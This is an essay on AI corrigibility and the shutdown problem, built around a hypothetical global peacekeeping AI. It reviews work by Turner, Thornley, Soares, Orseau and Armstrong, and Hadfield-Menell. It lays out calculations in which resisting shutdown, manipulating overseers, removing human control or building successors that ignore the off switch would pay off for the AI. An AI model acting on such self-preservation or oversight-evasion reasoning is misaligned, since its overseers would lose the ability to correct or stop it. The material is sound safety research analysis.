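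The gap in intelligence would most directly reduce people's understanding. Roman senators could tell whether a war was over, and legislators can see whether prices are rising. People living under the AI would also know whether an invasion had taken place, but they might not know what the AI was preparing to do next. Rost suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can judge it by its results.

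The Ten fell because soldiers stopped obeying them, but a superintelligent delegate that ran its own weapons would have no soldiers who could refuse. Refusal can also work against those with the legal right to take power back. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with AI assistance, describes how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because the company depended on staff who opposed it.

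### Whether an AI could be a more faithful delegate

A defender of delegation could reply that these safeguards exist because human officials are unreliable. An AI need not want glory, reward its friends or fear prosecution after leaving office. If its developers made it faithful to its mandate, including the recall clause, it might give up power as readily as Cincinnatus every time. Rost also considers it possible that a capable AI would reason that keeping human trust helps it govern well, and would accept correction for that reason.

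This reply assumes that developers can build such an AI and that others can verify their success. Rost points out that relying on the AI to value its constraints only restates the alignment problem. The reply also assumes that the mandate is good. Roman dictators appointed to end civil unrest often arbitrated and promoted social reforms. A delegate faithful only to the wording of its orders might have crushed the protesters instead.

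An AI that nobody can remove would also have to be much more faithful to its mandate than an official. Suppose that officials exceed their mandates in 10 per cent of appointments and that others reverse nine out of ten of these abuses, so that 1 per cent of appointments lead to lasting abuse. If nobody could reverse an AI's abuses, it would have to exceed its mandate less than 1 per cent of the time to do better, which is less than a tenth as often as the officials.

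This would be hard to demonstrate from a track record. If the chance of abuse were the same each time, it would take about 300 mandates in a row without abuse to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below 1 per cent. The Romans could learn from dozens of dictatorships, most of which risked much less than the whole world. States might appoint a worldwide peacekeeper only once, so they would have to rely on tests beforehand or on an understanding of how the AI makes its decisions.

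## Why a system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown

A peacekeeping AI that nobody could remove by force would give up power only if it chose to. A small model shows how that choice would depend partly on what the AI stood to lose.

### When resistance pays

Suppose an AI expects to achieve results worth V if it keeps running, and nothing if humans shut it down. It puts the chance of shutdown at q, and it can remove that chance entirely by paying a cost c. If it does nothing, it can expect (1 − q)V. If it prevents the shutdown, it gets V − c. Prevention is better whenever

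c < qV.

Suppose achieving its goal is worth V = 100 to the AI, being shut down first is worth 0, and the probability of shutdown is q = 0.2. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 80, so the AI gains by preventing shutdown if doing so uses up less than 20 of that value.

Control of global resources changes both sides of the inequality. An AI that runs one factory can achieve a limited amount by staying on, and it would struggle to stop its owners from cutting the power. A peacekeeping AI could shape the whole world for decades, so V would be much higher. Its sensors, weapons and backup copies could also make c much lower. The AI does better by resisting when the chance of shutdown is greater than c/V.

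| | V | c | Resistance pays if the chance of shutdown exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that runs a factory** | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| **AI with global resources** | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

In the model, prevention always works. Suppose instead that an attempt lowers the AI's payoff by 5 whether or not it succeeds, and that humans are certain to shut the AI down if it fails. With V at 100, an AI with an even chance of success expects 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 from resisting, compared with 80 from doing nothing. Resisting is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 85 per cent. A weak AI might therefore obey while a strong one with the same goal resisted.

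A large enough penalty for resisting reverses the result. If the AI loses 30 points for resisting, in addition to the 5 it loses by making the attempt, it loses 35 in total, which is more than the 20 it can gain. But when V is 10,000, the AI can gain 2,000, and the same penalty makes little difference. To work for every value of V, a penalty has to grow with V or rule out resistance altogether.

The result also changes if shutdown serves the AI's goal and so is worth W instead of 0. Preventing shutdown then gains the AI only q(V − W) − c. When W equals V, the AI has no reason to prevent shutdown, and when W is higher, it has a reason to bring about its own shutdown. Respect for the founders' instructions would raise W.

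### Counting possible goals

The model concerns one AI with one known goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how often the incentive to avoid shutdown would appear if the goal could be almost anything. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. Turner and colleagues held the states and actions fixed and varied the rewards.

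Suppose an AI can reach any of ten outcomes. Accepting shutdown leads to one of them, and staying on lets it choose among the other nine. If the rewards for all ten are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best 90 per cent of the time.

The symmetry argument gives the same figure without random draws. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the nine other outcomes makes staying on best. So every reward function that makes shutdown best has nine counterparts that make staying on best.

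Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. If shutdown is one of ten outcomes, ten different rewards can be assigned to those outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them, or one in ten. The researchers say that most reward functions favor an action if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favor that action as favor the alternative.

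The general theorem requires only one swap, so it guarantees only that at least half of each orbit supports the larger set of options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that further symmetries strengthen this result. In one small environment, they raise the guaranteed share that favours avoiding shutdown to three-quarters. The paper also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

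History would go on after a real AI peacekeeper was retired, so shutdown could lead to many different futures, but the AI could no longer choose among them. Its advantage from staying on comes from being able to choose. Suppose shutdown leads to one of nine futures at random, while staying on lets the AI pick the best of nine others. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average reward after shutdown is higher than the best of the others less than 1 per cent of the time.

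The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores temporary losses, so it would have no reason of this kind to resist a month's suspension if it expected to restart unchanged. Similarly, Turner and colleagues note that an optimal robot tends not to idle in the middle of a room forever, but it may still pass through that spot. Permanent shutdown is different because the agent can never leave it.

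Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and staying on usually gives an agent more of it. But gaining power can also slow an agent's progress toward its goal. They describe a small environment in which the move that brings more power is best for only a third of random reward functions.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems assume an optimal policy and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. In real tasks, trained systems usually lack some information and are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the main conclusions carry over.

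The theorem also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, whereas engineers choose among them deliberately. In the example with ten outcomes, a developer who wanted an AI to accept shutdown would try to pick from the 10 per cent of reward functions that favour it. The theorem then shows only that few reward functions would suit the developer, though Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to specify one without bad incentives.

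What the finished system pursues can also differ from the reward used in training. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, but this need not produce a system that tries to maximise reward or any other fixed quantity. Clark (2026) acknowledges in *The Veto Variable* that Turner has since made this argument. A trained model may instead have many habits and aims that depend on the situation. It might protect a task in one setting and abandon it without resistance in another, so no single V would describe the model.

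Thorstad examines an attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar to extend the theory to trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. In a situation unlike any in training, the agent is then no more likely to have learned a reward function that favours shutdown than one that swaps the rewards for shutdown and an alternative, and the more alternatives there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

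Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who finds an unattended albino snake is not more likely to steal it just because they could do many things with it. They have learned that stealing is wrong, and they apply that lesson to a new animal. AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour an unfamiliar one.

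This is a strong objection to treating behaviour outside training as random. It is less reassuring about a peacekeeping AI, because developers cannot rehearse retiring a system that actually controls the world's weapons. The system might treat the real request as just another shutdown request, or as a different kind of decision because much more depends on it.

### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences, which avoids the question of how to count goals. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button if it does nothing. Interfering might lower that chance to 5 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

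The First Theorem concerns an agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges actions by what it expects to follow.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it wants a higher chance of getting the one it prefers.
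- It does not mind shifts in probability between prospects that it values equally.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

A system with a goal will try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers that. If interfering changes only the chance of shutdown, even a slight preference is enough.

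The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It requires the first two conditions and completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley imagines an agent that always prefers discovering more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Its life may be short or long, and it may discover from zero to five facts in either. If it values a short life with three facts exactly as much as a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, so in at least 30 it cares whether its life is short or long.

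The Third Theorem says that a patient agent will sometimes achieve less now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and that a more patient agent will give up more. An agent is patient if it will give up some achievement now for enough later. The theorem keeps the conditions of the Second Theorem and also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. For example, Thornley's agent may prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If it would otherwise be shut down tomorrow, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

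An AI peacekeeper would need to be very patient, because some wars take decades to develop. Suppose it values this year's peace at 1 and each later year at a fixed fraction of the year before. If the fraction is 50 per cent, all the years together are worth 2. If it is 99 per cent, they are worth 100. In the simple model, an AI facing a 20 per cent chance of shutdown would give up as much as 0.4 to stay on if the fraction is 50 per cent, and as much as 20 if it is 99 per cent.

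Thornley intends the theorems to guide designers. To be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley finds no condition whose violation would clearly leave an agent both useful and shutdownable, though giving up completeness looks promising ("Later designs for agents that let themselves be stopped" describes that approach).

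The last of the six conditions is the most natural one to break. Developers would train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could tell whether the training had worked. An AI punished for blocking a person's access to the button might learn to avoid only that method. It could still build a decoy button, make threats or get another system to interfere. Its dislike of interference could also be strong enough to hold in every test but too weak to hold when an unprecedented opportunity arises after deployment. The fixed penalty in the simple model fails in the same way when V becomes very large.

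### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad thinks Thornley's First Theorem leaves out how a request to shut down can change an AI's preferences. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the things it finds on walks, but when told to drop them, it prefers to obey and does. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone objects, and then prefer to stop.

A request to shut down could make the AI prefer shutdown by changing what it believes. Suppose the AI had expected a value of 100 from staying on, but the request makes it consider a disaster that it would value at −400. If it now puts the chance of that disaster above 20 per cent, continuing is worth less than 0, so it prefers to shut down. The six conditions still hold in this case. The AI might also care about respecting the request itself, but that would break the condition that it does not care about interference.

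Thornley's doubts about training apply to this second possibility. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train the AI to have a special dislike of interference only if it were otherwise willing to ignore emphatic human warnings. An AI that sometimes disobeys might still be far from willing to cause a catastrophe.

The argument from belief works best when humans know something that the AI does not. A peacekeeper might understand the world far better than the governments that wanted to retire it, and might regard their vote as a mistake or as the work of an aggressor. Their request would then do little to lower its estimate of V, and its reason to comply would have to come mostly from respect for the decision itself.

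Thorstad also argues that the case for existential risk requires showing that AIs would resist shutdown when their own actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, not just in some situations, and such a catastrophe would also set back most goals an AI might have. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI would openly destroy the world. It applies less well to peacekeeping, where governments may want their power back while the AI is still preventing wars. Permanent rule against people's wishes could count as an existential catastrophe by Thorstad's definition, since it could destroy humanity's potential for a desirable future, but the AI might not regard it as one.

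Thorstad worries that designers who overestimate resistance to shutdown may give up too much performance to prevent it. This concern is strongest for ordinary assistants, whose owners can replace them if they misbehave.

### Which goals, and how much power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses standard decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and allow more choices later. Gallow does not find a bias towards survival. As Clark quotes the paper, "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival.

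Turner and colleagues reach a different result partly because their model treats shutdown as a single state with no further choices. If desires are instead assigned at random to whole courses of history, the agent is as likely to want one in which it no longer exists as one in which it does. Engineers don't give AI systems desires in either way. In a reply to critics, Gallow says the step to dispute is the probability distribution over desires, and asks anyone who rejects it to propose a better one.

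Gallow also sees two opposing effects when a choice keeps options open. The choice is favoured because more plans begin with it, but disfavoured because it leaves more to chance. Gallow does not know which effect would be stronger in a particular case. Still, these biases give little reassurance about a peacekeeper, which might have some reason to resist retirement and retraining even without any bias towards survival. Retirement would leave the future to governments it could not control, and retraining would replace its current desires.

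The philosophy paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing effective means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its current ends. If so, a peacekeeping AI could accept new aims without being irrational. But if it expected retraining to make its present aims fail, it might still act to prevent the retraining.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, an AI might have to choose between a larger army and a better laboratory, each useful for different things. This difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute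 power, because such power would serve nearly any goal. States that gave an AI peacekeeper authority over global coordination would be deliberately putting it close to that position.

### Human override as a cost

In the most recent version of the argument, Clark calls the human power to change an AI's goal or shut it down a veto. The veto's expected loss to the AI is the chance that humans use it multiplied by the loss if they do, or qV in the simple model. The AI faces this expected loss whatever its goal is, as long as achieving the goal requires the AI to keep running and the AI sees no benefit in being corrected.

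The AI can accept the veto, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, remove their power to use it, or escape to hardware they do not control. Clark compares each alternative with accepting the veto by weighing its expected gains against the resources it requires and the risk that it provokes the intervention it was meant to avoid.

The table applies this method to the example with V = 100 and q = 0.2, using invented figures. The veto lowers the AI's expected value by 20, so no response can gain more than 20. A response that is certain to provoke shutdown loses the 80 the AI would expect from complying. Removing human control gains the dependent AI at most 10, because it would lose the electricity and repairs that people supply.

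| Response | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Chance of provoking shutdown | Cost | Net gain over compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence the overseers** | 60% | 15 | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| **Remove human control, while dependent on humans** | 30% | 10 | 70% | 5 | −58 |
| **Remove human control, with its own power supply and weapons** | 99% | 20 | 1% | 1 | 18 |

An AI that depended on people would do best by quietly making them less likely to intervene, which could look like good behaviour from outside. Earning people's trust also makes them less likely to intervene. Clark distinguishes earned trust from manipulation by asking whether people still have an accurate view of the AI and could still stop it.

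An AI that valued everyone's welfare would have no reason to kill people, but it might still deceive and manipulate the few who could switch it off. Clark estimates that about 20,000 people in AI companies and regulatory bodies have this power, out of a world population of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 people per million. If the AI simply adds up welfare, and manipulation harms only the people it manipulates, the total harm is tiny compared with even a modest gain for everyone else. The power to shut down an AI peacekeeper might belong to the leaders of five states, which would make the harm even smaller.

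This conclusion fails if the AI treats people's autonomy as a limit it may not cross, or counts the loss of self-government as a harm to everyone. Clark accepts that most developed philosophical accounts that value autonomy would rule out the conclusion in one of these ways. But an AI may learn a cruder measure of welfare than its designers intended.

Clark limits the wider argument to what Clark calls a settled agent, one that expects no benefit from human correction. An AI unsure of its objective may value the veto as a source of information ("Early designs for accepting shutdown: indifference and uncertainty" examines this idea). Even an AI certain of its objective might want overseers to catch its mistakes. If the veto loses it 20 units of value but prevents errors that would lose it an average of 30, it does better by keeping the veto. This protection would weaken as the AI became more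 competent and expected to make fewer errors.

An AI that stops once its results are good enough, or looks only a short way ahead, may never consider the veto worth managing. The argument also doesn't establish how much an AI would lose by leaving the veto in place. If a well-behaved AI faces a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown and V is 100, the veto lowers its expected value by only 0.1, and almost any form of resistance would lower it more. Clark suspects that training produces settled agents by default, but admits that the present evidence leans the other way.

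Clark also tested whether current models could work out the argument themselves, giving eight leading models the premises without the paper's special terms. Six derived the full argument in most of their answers. Clark notes that this is not evidence about any deployed system's goals. It does make it harder to rely on a capable AI never noticing the incentive to avoid shutdown.

### How strong a claim survives

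An AI has a reason to resist shutdown if it has a goal that it can advance by staying on, expects the gain from resisting to exceed the cost, and gives less weight to accepting the shutdown decision than to that gain. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions. Thorstad and Gallow mainly dispute how often real agents would meet them.

The claim that systems generally tend to resist shutdown is harder to defend. It holds in Turner and colleagues' models when every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. Training could make resistance much rarer than the 90 per cent in the example, or leave it common in situations that nobody tested. Only evidence about particular systems can settle this (see "How current models behave when told to stop").

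Predicting whether a particular superintelligence would resist shutdown requires knowing what it values, how likely it thinks shutdown is and what it would lose by resisting. Nobody can know these things about a system that does not yet exist, but a peacekeeping mandate would settle some of them in advance, because the AI would have a great deal to achieve by staying in operation and would already have the means to do so. The main unknown would be whether it valued accepting the founders' decision enough to give that up. Founders who thought resistance only 10 per cent likely would expect the AI to obey, but they would still be accepting a one in ten chance that their procedure for retiring it would fail.

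## Early designs for accepting shutdown: indifference and uncertainty

An AI that expects to lose something by being shut down has a reason to resist, so designers might try to remove the loss. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with unknown motives and a guard with a finger on a detonator. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to its own destruction. Other researchers later tried making an AI unsure of what people want, so that it would treat their decision to stop it as information about what they want.

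### A shutdown button with compensation

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N rewards the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards a safe shutdown. The programmers want to combine the two so that the agent works until someone presses the button and then stops, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it.

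The simplest combination applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Its effect depends on the size of the reward for shutdown. Suppose a peacekeeping AI can achieve 100 units of utility through its ordinary work. It can leave the button alone, obstruct the programmers, or provoke them into pressing it. Obstructing and provoking each use up 5 of the 100 units.

| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 10 | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 150 | Expected utility with the correction |
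|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the button alone** | 20% | 82 | 110 | **100** |
| **Obstruct the programmers** | 1% | **94** | 96 | 95 |
| **Provoke a press** | 90% | 19 | **145** | 95 |

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 by staying on. It obstructs the programmers if the reward for shutdown is 10, and provokes them into shutting it down if the reward is 150. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm to get someone else to press it. A fixed reward of 100 would remove both incentives, but the AI would have a reason to resist again if it later expected to achieve 200 by staying on.

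The last column uses a correction that the agent recalculates for each first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

If someone presses the button, the AI receives U_S + f(a). The correction f(a) is the utility the AI expects without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. If the AI leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 10 = 90, and a press is worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as no press. The AI then gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, so it will not give up 5 points to do so.

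The AI still shuts down if someone presses the button. The correction depends only on the first action, which the AI has already taken by then, so it chooses the second action that scores highest under U_S. Before a press, the AI behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N that is certain nobody will ever press the button.

Indifference to shutdown would be valuable in an AI much better informed than its overseers, because its compliance would not depend on respect for their judgement. An indifferent peacekeeping AI could be convinced that the governments shutting it down were making a terrible mistake and still have no reason to stop them.

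### What an indifferent agent neglects

But the correction also removes the agent's reason to keep the button working. Suppose the peacekeeper is designing its successor, and connecting the successor to the shutdown button means giving up 1 point of ordinary work. The programmers have assigned a value of −1,000 to any outcome in which they press the button and the successor keeps running.

| | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total, with or without a press |
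|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successor that obeys the button** | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| **Successor that ignores the button** | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

An AI designed to be indifferent to shutdown would still build a successor that ignores the shutdown button. Programmers could add a penalty for doing so, but the correction that keeps the AI indifferent would grow to cancel it, however large the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI will not accept even the smallest cost to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They give the example of an agent that writes software for construction machinery and leaves out the code that would bring the machines to a safe halt.

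Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes in its goal that an AI able to modify itself should want to preserve the switch. The 2015 correction does not achieve this. A peacekeeper that rebuilt itself many times would drop parts of its stop mechanism whenever this saved a little effort, even without hostility towards its founders. Greater intelligence would make this worse, because the AI would find more of these savings and its overseers would find it harder to notice what was missing.

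Indifferent agents can also gain, by their own calculations, from arranging to be shut down after bad luck. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

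A peacekeeper could similarly arrange to be shut down as soon as a major war began, leaving the governments without it just when they needed it. It would value this arrangement as if it had prevented the wars, because every future in which it stayed on would be peaceful.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this fault. The neglect of successors looked harder to solve, because it comes from the balancing itself. They note that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids that neglect but still leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved more generally that an agent that maximises a single stream of reward cannot meet all the conditions set in 2015 across a broad class of environments.

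Programmers would also have to define a safe shutdown. On a building site, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished structure would require parts of the agent to keep running for days. The choice would be harder for a system keeping the peace between two armies. Fighting might start the night it stopped, but if it were allowed to run until the border was safe, the system itself would decide when the border was safe enough.

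### Learning that ignores interruptions

Engineers may need to interrupt a robot many times while it is still learning, and it may learn from the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers would rather it fetched boxes.

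Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's own choices instead of a feature of the world. Whether the robot still learns to stay indoors then depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action by the best choice available afterwards. The best choice outside is to carry the box, so the trip keeps its value of 1 however often people interrupt the robot. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the choice the robot actually makes next, even if a person forced it, and so values the trip at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it learn from the choice the robot would have made without the interruption.

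"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learner as safely interruptible if it eventually behaves in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The paper proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa have this property. It also proves a weaker version of the property for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but the proof shows that a great ability to learn does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

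The guarantee describes what happens in the limit, after unlimited experience. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the agent must keep trying every action in every situation, which a peacekeeper could not safely do. Interruptions also cannot be completely reliable, because an agent that people always stopped at the same point might never learn what lies beyond it. In the proof for the ideal agent, the chance that an interruption takes effect at step t is

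1 − 1/ln(t + 1),

which is about 93 per cent after a million steps and 95 per cent after a billion. Operators could press again after a failure, but they would be relying on a button that deliberately failed one time in twenty.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers gave the robot the correct reward, but governments might want to retire a peacekeeper because they think its goal is wrong. The proofs also leave open whether every learning method can be made safe this way, including methods that search directly for good behaviour without first estimating the value of each action.

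Like the indifferent agent, a safely interruptible learner acts as though nobody will stop it, so it does not prepare for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot whose owner switches it off at two o'clock every night should secure its work beforehand, and that getting it to do so may require a completely different solution. A peacekeeping system about to be retired would have much more to prepare, such as returning weapons and intelligence to governments.

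### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted to give an AI a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot considers an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to maximise that value, but it does not know what U is. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

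If the human knows U and chooses rationally, the human approves when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of U or less than 0 either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the highest expected value the robot can get without asking. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

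For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for a perfect judge has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the judge always prevents the bad outcome. The robot would therefore lower the expected value it is trying to maximize by 6 if it disabled its switch.

The robot accepts shutdown here because a human pressing the off switch is evidence about U. A lightning strike that disabled it at random would provide no such evidence, so the robot would do better to protect itself against lightning. The argument therefore fails if the AI comes to regard human decisions as closer to random events than to advice.

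### How much human error the AI will tolerate

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than the 1 point from acting at once only if e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. An AI this uncertain would defer even to a very poor judge. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more confident that the action is good.

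| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better while the human error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The more the AI knows, the less human error it tolerates. An AI that is completely certain of U defers only to a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether something had gone wrong, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A superintelligence might likewise consider its overseers too error-prone to defer to.

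They also derive a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The AI's gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, is

σ²r − |μ|c.

Here r measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the true value of the action, and c is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. As the AI learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the benefit of asking, but the loss from being wrongly overruled remains if the human keeps making mistakes.

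Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure, but it would then be much less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the required balance as delicate, since a robot that is too uncertain keeps stopping to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a peacekeeper would.

Waiting can also make the result worse. In the row for 99 per cent, a perfect judge improves the result by only 0.2, so the AI would act at once if waiting reduced the result by more than that. A peacekeeper that had to stop an invasion within hours could lose far more by waiting for five governments to reply.

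### Asking without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that learning what someone wants is different from deferring to them. The paper adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first and doing as Alice says is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would turn down the booking in the 10 per cent of cases where its value is negative.

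That half-point advantage disappears if Rob sometimes mishears her. With a 5 per cent chance of confusing yes with no, asking and obeying is worth only about 38.5. Even after hearing "no", Rob should think there is a 32 per cent chance that Alice would like the hotel, because she was so likely to want it beforehand. Booking anyway is worth about 11 on average, so Rob has no reason to obey the "no", though he might still have a reason to ask.

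A peacekeeper that thought a vote to retire it was a mistake might reason the same way. Governments could not easily correct it by repeating the instruction, because it might attribute each repetition to the same mistake.

Neth also questions whether an advanced AI would always value learning. The proof assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI built to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. One that doubts its own future reasoning may also refuse information, and some doubt would be sensible because perfect updating is computationally intractable. An AI might still accept shutdown in these cases, but the proof no longer guarantees that it would.

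Asking may also change what people want. Rob's proposal could alter Alice's tastes, and Neth notes that an AI might have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. If an AI had changed governments' preferences in this way, it could ask their permission every time and never be refused.

### Mistakes about what people value

The off-switch game assumes that the AI's uncertainty includes the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programmer makes an error in the AI's model of human values. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what to value from human behaviour.)

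In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An AI with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about which case is true.

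The error and the bad case occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 points to the average score. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty AI treats the instruction as evidence about which case is true and prefers to continue in both.

The result improves if engineers hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown instruction regardless of what it believes. The human can then order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. This scores 1 point in the 90 per cent of cases where the AI works properly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI will bypass the button if it finds a way to. Carey also tried compensating the AI for shutdown, and found that it would still avoid the button for a slight gain, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware.

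People need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore wants the button to depend on a small, simple module whose code engineers can rigorously verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI would also need a small incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Engineers would then have fewer things to get right, but a superintelligence would be much better than they are at finding a way around the module.

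Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2015. They imagined an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. Such an AI would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a more comic example, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could correct its choice of colour, but the AI would not treat their horror at the paperclips as evidence against the plan.

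A peacekeeping system could accept correction about how to prevent wars and still be certain that preventing them mattered more than self-government. Its founders might see it accept thousands of small corrections and conclude that it would also accept being shut down.

### When the AI has finished learning

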